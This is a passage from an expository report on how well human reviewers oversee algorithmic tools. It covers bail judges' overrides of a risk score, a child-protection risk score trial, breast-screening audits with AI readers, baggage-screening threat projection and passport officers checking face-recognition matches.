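Airports may benefit more from the same number of fake threats, because almost no bags there contain real ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, based on millions of searches in a smartphone game about baggage screening, reports very poor detection of the rarest items and describes a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection. If that relationship holds, raising the share of bags with threats from 0.001% to 3% would improve detection far more than raising it from 2% to 5%. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted projection than at airports that had not. However, airports that adopt a new system may differ in other ways, and the American performance data are classified.

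Teaching requires feedback and a wide range of examples, and it can take place outside the working day. In a simulated luggage search over five sessions, practice raised people's sensitivity to knives. They recognised the knives more often once they looked at them, which Becker's probes did not improve, but they scanned the bags no better. The skill was partly specific to the shapes they had practised on, and they did worse with unfamiliar knives. Screeners who practise on a library that never changes would therefore learn to recognise the particular images in it. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaces at least 10% of its images every year.

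Scoring has the most direct evidence from real work, because scores at one airport predicted who would find real items. It needs many hidden cases that are equally hard for everyone. Immediate feedback makes this more difficult, since it shows people which cases were fake and helps them recognise the next one. An agency that wants to score officers on old cases could delay feedback until it has retired those cases, but the officers would learn less.

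Scoring also changes how people feel about being tested. In the airport study that Becker and colleagues cite, screeners said that the fictional threats made the work more engaging. Officers who could lose pay over such tests may resent them. If only misses count against officers, they also have a reason to object too often. An agency could reduce both problems by telling officers that it seeds test cases, as Chen and Howe did with their participants, and by counting wrong objections as well as missed errors.

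## Courts and child protection: overrides compared with outcomes

An airport knows which fictional weapons a screener missed, but it rarely finds out about real ones. A criminal court learns more, because when a judge rejects an algorithm's advice to detain someone, the court later sees whether that person missed a hearing or was rearrested. In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues used such records to assess the overrides of 62 bail judges.

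### Bail decisions in one American city

The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to adopt a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The software assigns points for facts such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions, then converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

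Judges also receive a report with facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant has a telephone. They generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video link and usually lasts less than five minutes. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, so researchers have an unusually clear standard for judging their decisions.

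Between October 2016 and March 2020, these judges decided 37,855 cases and released 83% of the defendants. They overrode 18% of all recommendations (12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain). All the judges had been trained on the scoring system.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

As with the strict and lenient loan officers, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone makes no difference. If a judge released 83% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

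Judges detained some people whom the algorithm would have released, so the data don't show whether those people would have committed misconduct, a problem known as selective labels. The court's rota helped the researchers estimate what was missing. About 60 judges took turns in a court that never closed, so chance largely determined which judge handled a defendant arrested at a given time. Some judges released almost everyone for whom the algorithm recommended release, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 13.8% of the group would have committed misconduct if judges had released them all. They repeated this for other cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in the judges' range.

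Without the rota, estimates of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would range from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. On average, this was 2.4 percentage points more than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rates (95% interval about 1.4 to 3.4). An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. A judge can make many good overrides and still do slightly worse overall, so this doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were wrong.

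Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 97%.

If judges had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the rate among the people they did release. This implies a rate of only about 9% among the people they detained. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a rate of 20%, but there is little evidence here that judges detained the riskier defendants, as they are supposed to.

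Judges might look worse than they are if they care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% in every group when they divided defendants by race, age, education or severity of the charge.

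The study compares judges who had the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, and most of the judges did worse. It doesn't include judges working without advice, so it can't show whether the tool improved their decisions.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to say with confidence which six or so beat the algorithm. To study their habits, Angelova and colleagues formed a broader group of "high-skill" judges, which included every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. Some of these judges may therefore have done slightly worse than the algorithm.

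Judges' skill was fairly stable. The researchers estimated each judge's performance separately in the first and second halves of their cases. Judges who were predicted from their first half to be one point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm as often as the others did for defendants with similar risk scores and records, so a court that monitored override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The groups also did not differ significantly in years of experience, sex, race, party, legal training or work as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but so many traits were tested that one result this strong could easily be due to chance.

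The more and less skilled judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or with an aggravating factor on file, although both facts do predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the less skilled gave more weight to race, while the more skilled gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

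Better judges set money bail about 10 percentage points less often for defendants with the same risk score. They more often ordered supervision (by 13 points), treatment for drug or alcohol problems (9 points) and no contact with the victim (7 points). If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of these judges may have had better results because they helped the people they released rather than because they predicted their conduct more accurately, so a course in prediction could teach the wrong skill.

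The two groups also reacted differently after hearing a case in which a defendant already on release had been arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendant. Even so, the less skilled judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not change. Across all judges, the fall was concentrated among non-white defendants, and the misconduct rate barely changed.

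One vivid failure made many judges harsher without making them more accurate, whereas an early failure in the Berlin simulator made students check the aid more carefully. The students could open the readings to see whether the aid was right, but a bail judge has nothing comparable to check before releasing a defendant.

### Training judges or choosing who may override

Angelova and colleagues suggest that training judges to ignore race and to ask what a defendant can afford before setting money bail could help. They also suggest that judges might benefit from regular feedback about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. They do not estimate the effect of either measure.

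The proposed feedback should be changed to cover defendants who returned to court as well as those who did not, particularly for judges who overreact to single cases. A judge who hears only about those who did not return will notice that many had no telephone, but will not learn how many people without one came back.

The study estimates that full automation would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year with the same number of people released, but it too gives no estimate for limiting overrides to the best judges. Its averages allow a rough calculation. The less skilled group did 3.5 points worse than the algorithm and the better group did 1.5 points better, which implies that the better group handled about a fifth of cases. If only that group could override the algorithm, misconduct would fall by about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 under full automation.

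Nearly all the gain would therefore come from stopping the other judges' overrides. The remaining 0.3 points is probably an overestimate, because the researchers identified the better judges from the same cases they used to measure those judges' success. The court would also need a long record before it could choose the better judges. The average judge in the study had about 600 cases over nearly three and a half years, which was still too few to rank individual judges reliably.

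### Feedback trials with judges

Two of the three researchers have set out to test feedback directly. Dobbie and Yang (2020) registered a trial, *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, with about 50 bail judges in Texas. Half were to receive private figures on their release rates and on how many of the people they released stayed free of new arrests, broken down by race, alongside public report cards. The William T. Grant Foundation's project summary, also titled *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, adds that the team would email the material every month or two and track whether judges opened it.

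Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, later planned a larger trial with about 180 judges. Between March 2023 and March 2025, 90 judges chosen at random would receive private feedback and the other 90 would carry on as before. The feedback would show each judge's release rate and "good conduct rate", the share of released defendants who came to court and had no new arrest within three months. Judges would first see their past figures and then updates, for instance every six months.

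Showing both rates together keeps strict judges from looking skilled just because they are strict, but six months yields little evidence about one judge. At the average caseload in the city Angelova studied, a judge would release about 75 defendants in that time, and about 12 of them would commit misconduct. The 95% interval for that judge's misconduct rate would run from 9% to 26%, so most changes from one update to the next would be noise.

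The registry entry for the larger trial, dated May 2023, contains no results, and neither trial appears to have led to a published paper as of December 2026. But at Brown University in January 2026, Dobbie described results from a five-year experiment in two court systems, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026). Researchers first surveyed the judges, many of whom were wrong about their own release rates and the racial gaps in them. The judges then received training, accurate statistics for their court and figures on their own decisions. Their beliefs became more accurate, but the gap between their release rates for white and non-white defendants stayed the same.

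This is the most direct evidence so far on how outcome figures affect professional decision-makers, and it is discouraging but thin. The student newspaper does not link the talk to a particular registered trial or give the number of judges, so a small improvement could have gone undetected. The experiment was about racial disparities, and judges could in principle have become better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes without changing those disparities. Still, the result should worry anyone who evaluates a course with a questionnaire, because a survey of these judges would have indicated that the training had worked.

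### Recommendations as cover for mistakes

A change in Kentucky law may help explain why a judge might learn something and not act on it. In the spring of 2011, judges there saw whether an algorithm rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk, but received no recommendation. That June, the legislature began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk ratings stayed the same, so the change separated what judges knew from what the state advised them to do.

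About 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had waived money bail in only 32% of them before the law, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants who scored 13 points, the highest moderate score, with those who scored 14, the lowest high score. After the law, judges became more lenient towards the first group and treated the second as before. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* puts the increase in lenient decisions at 30% to 40% for marginal cases, while McKay's article gives 50%.

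Judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences they faced for a mistake. Only a bad release is visible as a mistake, and the recommendation let judges pass some of the blame for it to the legislature. Albright did not measure blame directly, but the explanation fits the pattern well.

Elections put similar pressure on judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. An auditor counting overrides during the campaign might have concluded that these judges had learned to trust the algorithm.

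If reviewers follow advice because it protects them, explaining automation bias to them will not change much. A benefits officer who gets into trouble for cancelling a real debt, but never for confirming a false one that the software recommended, has a good reason to confirm. The Dutch data protection authority advises assuring reviewers that they can reject an outcome without being penalised, which addresses this problem if the agency keeps that promise.

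The effect of this protection from blame may not last, however. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that the same law changed bail-setting considerably but raised releases only slightly, and that these changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The law still offered the same protection, so fear of blame cannot fully explain the judges' decisions. An agency that introduces a tool and a training course together, and measures the results after three months, may likewise record a change that will have largely disappeared two years later.

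### A risk score for child protection teams

A field experiment in Colorado had a much better outcome. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30%. For a randomly chosen half of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

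The score came almost entirely from the household's past contact with child protection. It did not include the new allegation, which a team member read aloud before anyone looked at the score. The score came with no recommendation, so workers had nothing to override in the strict sense. They had to decide how much weight to give the household's record relative to the new allegation.

Workers knew what went into the score and what it predicted, and before the trial they practised on examples in which following it would be a mistake. In one, a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child with no history. The score may be low, but state law requires an investigation. In another, a family has a long history, but the new report doesn't describe anything that the law counts as abuse or neglect. The score will be high, but the team should not investigate. This training resembles error exposure,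 though workers studied prepared examples instead of discovering failures themselves. The examples also showed them exactly what the score did not account for.

The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which measure harm independently of what social workers decided to investigate.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change when the score was available | p |
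|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance-related | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures improved, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and another reasonable method, counting separate visits, gives p = 0.10. The evidence that children were better off is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

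When teams had the score, they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not investigate more families overall, nor did they simply pick those with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they talked more about the household's structure and what had changed since earlier reports, neither of which they could learn from the score.

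### Fairness with and without the score

Without the score, Black children whose predicted risk was below the median were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. With the score, the two groups were investigated at comparable rates. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Gaps in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and their counterparts also narrowed by roughly 50% to 80%, but these reductions are not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a fault in how their software did the calculation.

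Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the algorithm together did better than either alone, both in fairness and in protecting children. Their trial compared workers with and without the algorithm's score, but they had to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone, because letting it decide cases by itself was neither legal nor practical. They think it would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families, and that workers' judgement prevented this.

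The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the one from the bail court. Most bail judges made the algorithm's choices worse, but they might have done even worse without it. The social workers also worked in more favourable circumstances. They discussed each case as a group and always had the most important piece of evidence, the new allegation, which the algorithm lacked. Bail judges usually decided alone, from a report in which some of the extra facts were useful and others irrelevant.

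### Training and tool in the same trial

The training taught workers precisely how to combine the score with the allegation, but it is unclear whether this was essential or irrelevant to the result, because the same trained workers decided the cases with and without the score. The Lahore trial of physicians with and without a chatbot has the same limitation.

Some details suggest that supervisors remembered what the course taught. At the end of the 17-month trial, they still correctly described the score as a summary of history and not a full measure of future danger, although those who used the score every week may have remembered its limits without the course. The benefits were about the same for children who entered the trial in its first, second and third quarters, with no sign that teams were learning to use the tool better or forgetting how. Children who entered in the last quarter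 showed no benefit, but there was little time left to observe them.

Adding untrained comparison groups, which the physicians' trials also lacked, is difficult when about 170 workers are in constantly changing teams, because one trained worker can explain the tool to the other four on the team. Assigning whole counties to training or no training would avoid this problem but would require many counties.

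### What court and agency records can show about a course

Records like these are a good way to find where training is needed. Angelova's data show some of the facts that less skilled judges misread, which help a course designer more than a general warning about bias. The data also show that differences between judges persist, so a course has something to correct.

These results do not show that a course would correct the problem. Better judges pay more attention to drug use and mental health, but telling the others to do the same may only give them more facts to misread. Every judge in the city had learned the scoring system, so its records include no untrained judges for comparison. They show only that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm after this training.

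Luck can distort a comparison of reviewers before and after a course, as it did in the self-assessment tutorial. If the city sent its worst judges for training, the change between the two halves of their cases suggests that almost a third of the problem might disappear even if the course had no effect. The drop might be larger if the court did not correct its figures for noise. If judges volunteer instead, the course may attract those who were already keen to improve.

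A court can avoid both problems by choosing at random which judges attend first. If the city trained 31 of its 62 judges and followed everyone for another three and a half years, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 1.8 percentage points in the misconduct rate, based on the variation between judges in Angelova's data. That is three quarters of the average gap between judges and the algorithm, which would be a large effect for a course. Adjusting for each judge's earlier record would make smaller effects detectable, as would pooling data from several cities that randomize in the same way.

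## Breast screening: reader audits, test sets and cancer follow-up

Breast screening programmes routinely collect information about how good each person's decisions were, which researchers in other fields had to work out from court and agency records. The programmes record which women each reader (the radiologist or other specialist who interprets the X-rays) sends for more tests, and later check which women had cancer. Most of the evidence concerns people reading without AI, but it includes randomised trials of teaching and feedback with professionals.

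### From mammogram to cancer registry

In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting usually decides. Recalled women have more scans and sometimes a biopsy, so the programme soon learns whether they have cancer. The other women are not due for screening again until their next round, often two or three years later. If a doctor finds breast cancer in one of them before then, it counts as an interval cancer. Programmes learn about these mainly from cancer registries, which collect diagnoses from a whole region.

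*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a Dutch study, followed 99,013 screened women for two years:

| | Cancer | No cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 704 | 2,858 |
| Not recalled | 162 | 95,289 |

The programme found 704 of 866 cancers, a sensitivity of 81%. Screening largely avoids the selective labels problem that bail courts face, because a cancer that readers miss is usually found later.

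Some of the 704 cancers in the table might never have harmed the woman, but each counts as a success. Many of the 162 interval cancers were probably not reading errors. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 31%. If the Dutch proportion was similar, readers there overlooked about 50 cancers that they could have seen.

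Programmes can also break these results down by reader. In *Impact of an educational intervention designed to reduce unnecessary recall*, Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012) drew on four American registries that link readers' findings to later diagnoses. Each radiologist's report showed their sensitivity, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the reader did not recall), recall rate, cancers found per 1,000 women, and share of recalls that turned out to be cancer. Each figure appeared beside colleagues' figures and a national benchmark.

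Most American facilities can't link their mammograms to a cancer registry, according to *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017), so they can count unnecessary recalls but not missed cancers. A radiologist who sees only false alarms may become too reluctant to recall patients, much as a loan officer who sees only defaults may become too strict.

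### How few cancers one reader sees

In wealthy countries, screening finds about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Look how far we have come*, an article on an Australian training programme. British readers must interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, which at the lower rate would include about 40 cancers. American radiologists often see far fewer. The 58 radiologists for whom Miglioretti and colleagues could estimate sensitivity had seen an average of 26 cancers each in three years.

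Twenty-six cancers are too few to judge an individual radiologist. One who recalled 23 of 26 women with cancer has a measured sensitivity of 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 96%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in sensitivity from 80% to 90%, a programme would need about 200 cancers before a course and another 200 after it. The British reader would take five years before the course and five years after it to see that many. A reader at the American average would take 23 years before and 23 years after, plus the wait for interval cancers.

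Double reading gives faster feedback on some misses. When the second reader spots a cancer the first missed, the biopsy confirms it soon after. But a cancer that both missed goes undetected until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening.

### PERFORMS and other test sets

Britain audits its readers and also tests them through PERFORMS, which is compulsory for all readers in the national screening programme. Twice a year, they interpret a set of 60 cases. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes the set as a mixture of challenging cancers, benign findings and normal mammograms. The organisers choose cases with known outcomes, with advice from experienced radiologists. Readers see how their answers compare with the pathology results, an expert panel's opinion and their colleagues' scores.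 A score far below the rest can lead to a review of the reader's work or more training.

A test set lets readers see many cancers in a few hours, and every reader sees the same ones. Its value depends on whether people who do well on it also do well in practice. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored higher than readers who both found few and recalled many women unnecessarily. But *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) reported only a weak correlation between cancers missed in the test and in practice. The correlation was 0.228 among 536 readers, so one measure explains about 5% of the variation in the other.

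Miglioretti and colleagues found an even weaker correlation between test and clinical sensitivity in the United States. It was 0.15 across their five test sets, and the interval included zero. For the two sets with fewer and harder cancers it was 0.46, but the estimates for single sets varied widely. One was −0.51, which would mean that radiologists with higher sensitivity in the clinic tended to have lower sensitivity on the test.

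Part of the problem is that the clinical figures are noisy. When a radiologist's sensitivity is calculated from 26 cancers, chance alone typically shifts it by about 7 percentage points, so even a perfect test could not predict it closely. A test like PERFORMS is therefore a reasonable way to identify readers whose work deserves a closer look, but a poor basis for penalising anyone.

Test scores also can't show how many cancers radiologists miss at work, where cancer is rare. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 mammograms with cancer into the ordinary work of six radiologists, slowly enough that about 1% of cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but 12% when they read the same images in a test where half the cases were cancers. This is the low-prevalence effect again, though the two settings also differed in other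 ways.

### A trial of two courses

Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, tested whether teaching improves how radiologists read mammograms. They first tested radiologists on 109 mammograms and noted which kinds of abnormality the radiologists often missed or misjudged. They then built two courses around 40 new cases of these kinds, 18 of them cancers. For each case, the radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, marked the suspicious spot, and then learned whether they had been right and why.

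The researchers randomly assigned 119 radiologists to work through the cases alone on a DVD, to attend a one-day seminar with two experts, or to a control group. All three groups received reports on their test results. 102 radiologists completed a second test of 110 mammograms, usually three to nine months after the course. The table gives results for 101 radiologists, with changes in d′ calculated from the group averages.

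| | Seminar (25) | DVD (36) | Control (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled and correctly located | 62.0% → 66.1% | 66.1% → 69.8% | 65.5% → 65.8% |
| Women without cancer not recalled | 69.3% → 69.2% | 65.8% → 67.8% | 64.1% → 67.5% |
| Cases that experts would recall, recalled and correctly located | 51.3% → 61.2% | 52.3% → 63.1% | 54.4% → 61.4% |
| Change in d′ for cancer | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.10 |

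Geller and colleagues concluded that the DVD worked. After they adjusted for earlier scores, the DVD group had improved more than the control group at recalling the cases that experts would recall (odds ratio 1.34, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.81). But neither course significantly improved cancer detection. The DVD seems to have calibrated radiologists to expert opinion, but not clearly to whether patients had cancer.

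They also report a significant improvement in the share of the DVD group's recalls that turned out to be cancer. The unadjusted figures hardly support this, because the share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the DVD group and 2.1 in the control group.

The seminar did slightly worse. After adjustment, its participants recalled more women without cancer than the control group did, so some of their extra detections may have come from being quicker to suspect cancer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers moved radiologists who couldn't attend the seminar into the other two groups, which may have left busy people out of the seminar group.

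The control group's d′ rose about as much as the seminar group's, although the control group took no course. Feedback on the first test, familiarity with the software or an easier second test could explain this. An employer who had tested only the people on the course would have credited the course with the whole gain.

### Sending readers their own results

Carney and colleagues tried outcome feedback instead of practice cases and measured its effect in ordinary work. Many American radiologists recall women at rates above the benchmark. In a one-hour online programme, participants saw their individual reports and learned how rare cancer was among their own patients and how fear of lawsuits can raise recall rates. They then wrote down what they planned to change. The researchers randomly assigned some radiologists to take the programme at once and others later.

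Recall rates did not improve after the programme. Over the next nine months, the odds that a radiologist who had completed it would recall a woman rose by 12% relative to the comparison group (odds ratio 1.12, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.27). Radiologists who had set themselves realistic goals did no better. Like the judges whose beliefs about their own decisions became more accurate, these radiologists learned about a problem but changed little in how they worked.

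This doesn't prove that outcome feedback is useless. Of 196 eligible radiologists, only 41 finished the programme, and the analysis of those who completed it included 22 in one group and nine in the other. The raw recall rates moved the opposite way, falling slightly in the first group and rising slightly in the second. Carney and colleagues suggest that one hour was too short. Radiologists also learned from the reports that they recalled too many women, but not which ones, so the programme was mostly an appeal to change their criterion for recall.

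Readers may learn more from the cases themselves. *Incorporating adult learning theory into interventions to reduce recall rate* (Khan, Smith and Wason, 2021) reports that readers in Bradford, in northern England, had settled into two groups. One group recalled fewer than 5% of women, while the other recalled more and did not change despite years of mentoring. The readers with low recall rates also led the clinics that examine recalled women, so they regularly saw whether their suspicions were right. That may be why they recalled fewer women, although people who choose clinic work may differ in other ways.

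### Larger gains in weaker studies

Studies without a control group report much better results. In one described by Carney and colleagues, 12 radiologists' cancer detection rate rose by 40% after a course of three or four days. Most of them had never taken such a course, and mammography teaching was in its early days, so radiologists today might gain less.

At Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health provider, managers compared radiologists' results with published benchmarks and followed up on weaknesses, for instance by requiring second opinions until a radiologist improved. Within a few years, radiologists were finding more cancers, and finding them earlier, without recalling more women. This is encouraging because it happened in real screening. But second opinions catch cancers even if the first reader learns nothing, so it is unclear how much the radiologists learned from the feedback.

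Chen and colleagues reported on a special PERFORMS test set meant to reduce unnecessary recalls. The recall rate fell significantly among 317 British readers who took the ordinary tests before and after it. However, the set was optional, and the report describes no control group. A lower recall rate is an improvement only if readers don't miss more cancers.

According to Radiology Business' *Additional training helps radiologists interpret screening mammograms*, a systematic review of 18 studies found that sensitivity improved in every test-set study that measured it. Recall rates improved in 83% of the studies that measured them in actual screening. These counts weight weak and strong studies equally and don't show how large the improvements were. The randomised trials by Geller's and Carney's teams had less encouraging results.

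### How readers worked with AI in Germany and Sweden

PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites and was, as far as its researchers knew, the largest study of AI in screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software tags mammograms that look clearly harmless as normal and has a "safety net" for those that look highly suspicious. The reader first judges such a mammogram without help. If the reader sees nothing wrong, the software raises an alert, marks the area and prompts a second look, and the reader accepts or rejects the suggestion. Two readers still examine every mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference.

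Before using the AI, readers all took the manufacturer's standard training, which covered the software's functions and the meaning of its tags and alerts. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, at similar recall rates. This comparison is weak evidence about the training's effect, because 108 of the 119 radiologists read for both groups. Readers also chose case by case whether to use the AI, so the researchers adjusted for that choice.

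The alerts amount to a small audit of overrides. Readers saw 2,233 of them, accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other reader might have caught some of them.

Nobody knew at publication how many of the 1,156 rejections were mistakes. If cancer had been as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, readers would have dismissed about 220 cancers. The true number is probably lower, since readers presumably rejected the least convincing alerts. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women whose alerts were rejected for two to three years. This should show which of those alerts preceded a cancer diagnosis.

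MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure used with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two readers examined mammograms that scored 10, and one reader examined the rest. Readers looked at each image first without the software's marks and then with any it had made.

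*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Readers and software together were therefore better at telling cancer from harmless findings, not just more willing to recall women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't show what any reader preparation contributed.

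*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had found it suspicious. The AI could not influence the first two opinions, so any automation bias would have to arise in the conference.

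### Learning to catch the software's mistakes

Auditing methods carry over to AI with little change, as long as the programme also records the reader's first judgement. The German alerts and the Swedish reading order both allow this, because readers can form an opinion before they see the AI's marks.

However, single reading may remove some feedback. In MASAI, most mammograms had no second reader who could catch what the first had missed. If the software missed the cancer too, the reader would learn of it years later or never. Readers who work this way could plausibly learn less from their mistakes, though these studies did not test this.

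Cancers wrongly tagged as normal are also much rarer than cancers overall. In PRAIM's AI group, readers found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 mammograms that the software tagged as normal, or one in about 7,700. A reader with 5,000 mammograms a year, 59% of them tagged normal, would find such a cancer about once every two and a half years. Readers may have missed others, but they would hear about those even later. Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. The shorter time may be sensible, since the tagged images are easier, but it leaves little time to notice a cancer that the software tagged as normal.

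Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training to counter automation bias, but their recommendation is based on expert opinion rather than a trial. The studies of PERFORMS do not show that people who read well alone are also good at correcting an AI. This is plausible, though, because long experience partly protected the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested from automation bias.

A test set could provide practice that ordinary work does not. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI system on 600 PERFORMS cases that British readers had already interpreted. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* reports that Chen and co-authors suggested such schemes could monitor AI as they monitor people. The same results would show organisers which cases the software gets wrong. To provide error exposure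 with genuine mistakes, organisers could give readers some of these cases with the AI's actual output, mixed with cases it gets right, and explain the answers afterwards.

Any benefit in real screening is conjecture, but a programme could test for one by giving the set to a randomly chosen half of its readers first. The number of cancers readers find in scans tagged normal would be a poor measure of success, since PRAIM's readers found only 20 in about 20 months. Alerts would give an answer sooner, because readers rejected more than a thousand of them in the same period and cancer registries can show which of those women were later diagnosed with cancer.

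## Comparisons and case reports from operating programmes

Breast screening programmes can check readers' decisions against cancers found later. Most organisations keep no comparable records of outcomes, so the evidence about their reviewers comes from tests of staff, audits and accounts of what went wrong. Some of the best evidence concerns passport officers who use face recognition software, because psychologists have tested them on tasks close to their real work.

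### Passport officers and lists of similar faces

The Australian Passport Office uses software to compare each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders. The software lists the closest matches, and an officer checks whether any of them shows the applicant under another name, which would suggest fraud. Usually none does, but the strangers on the list look like the applicant because the software picked them from more than a million people.

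In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) made test lists of eight faces from real passport photographs. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or answer that it wasn't there. Some were ordinary passport officers, who had a little training and checked such lists among many other tasks. Others were specialist examiners, who study faces in detail when a colleague suspects fraud.

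| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had worked for the office for an average of eight years and checked about 60 lists a day, but they did no better than untrained people. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. White and colleagues estimate that human errors roughly halve the accuracy measured for the software alone.

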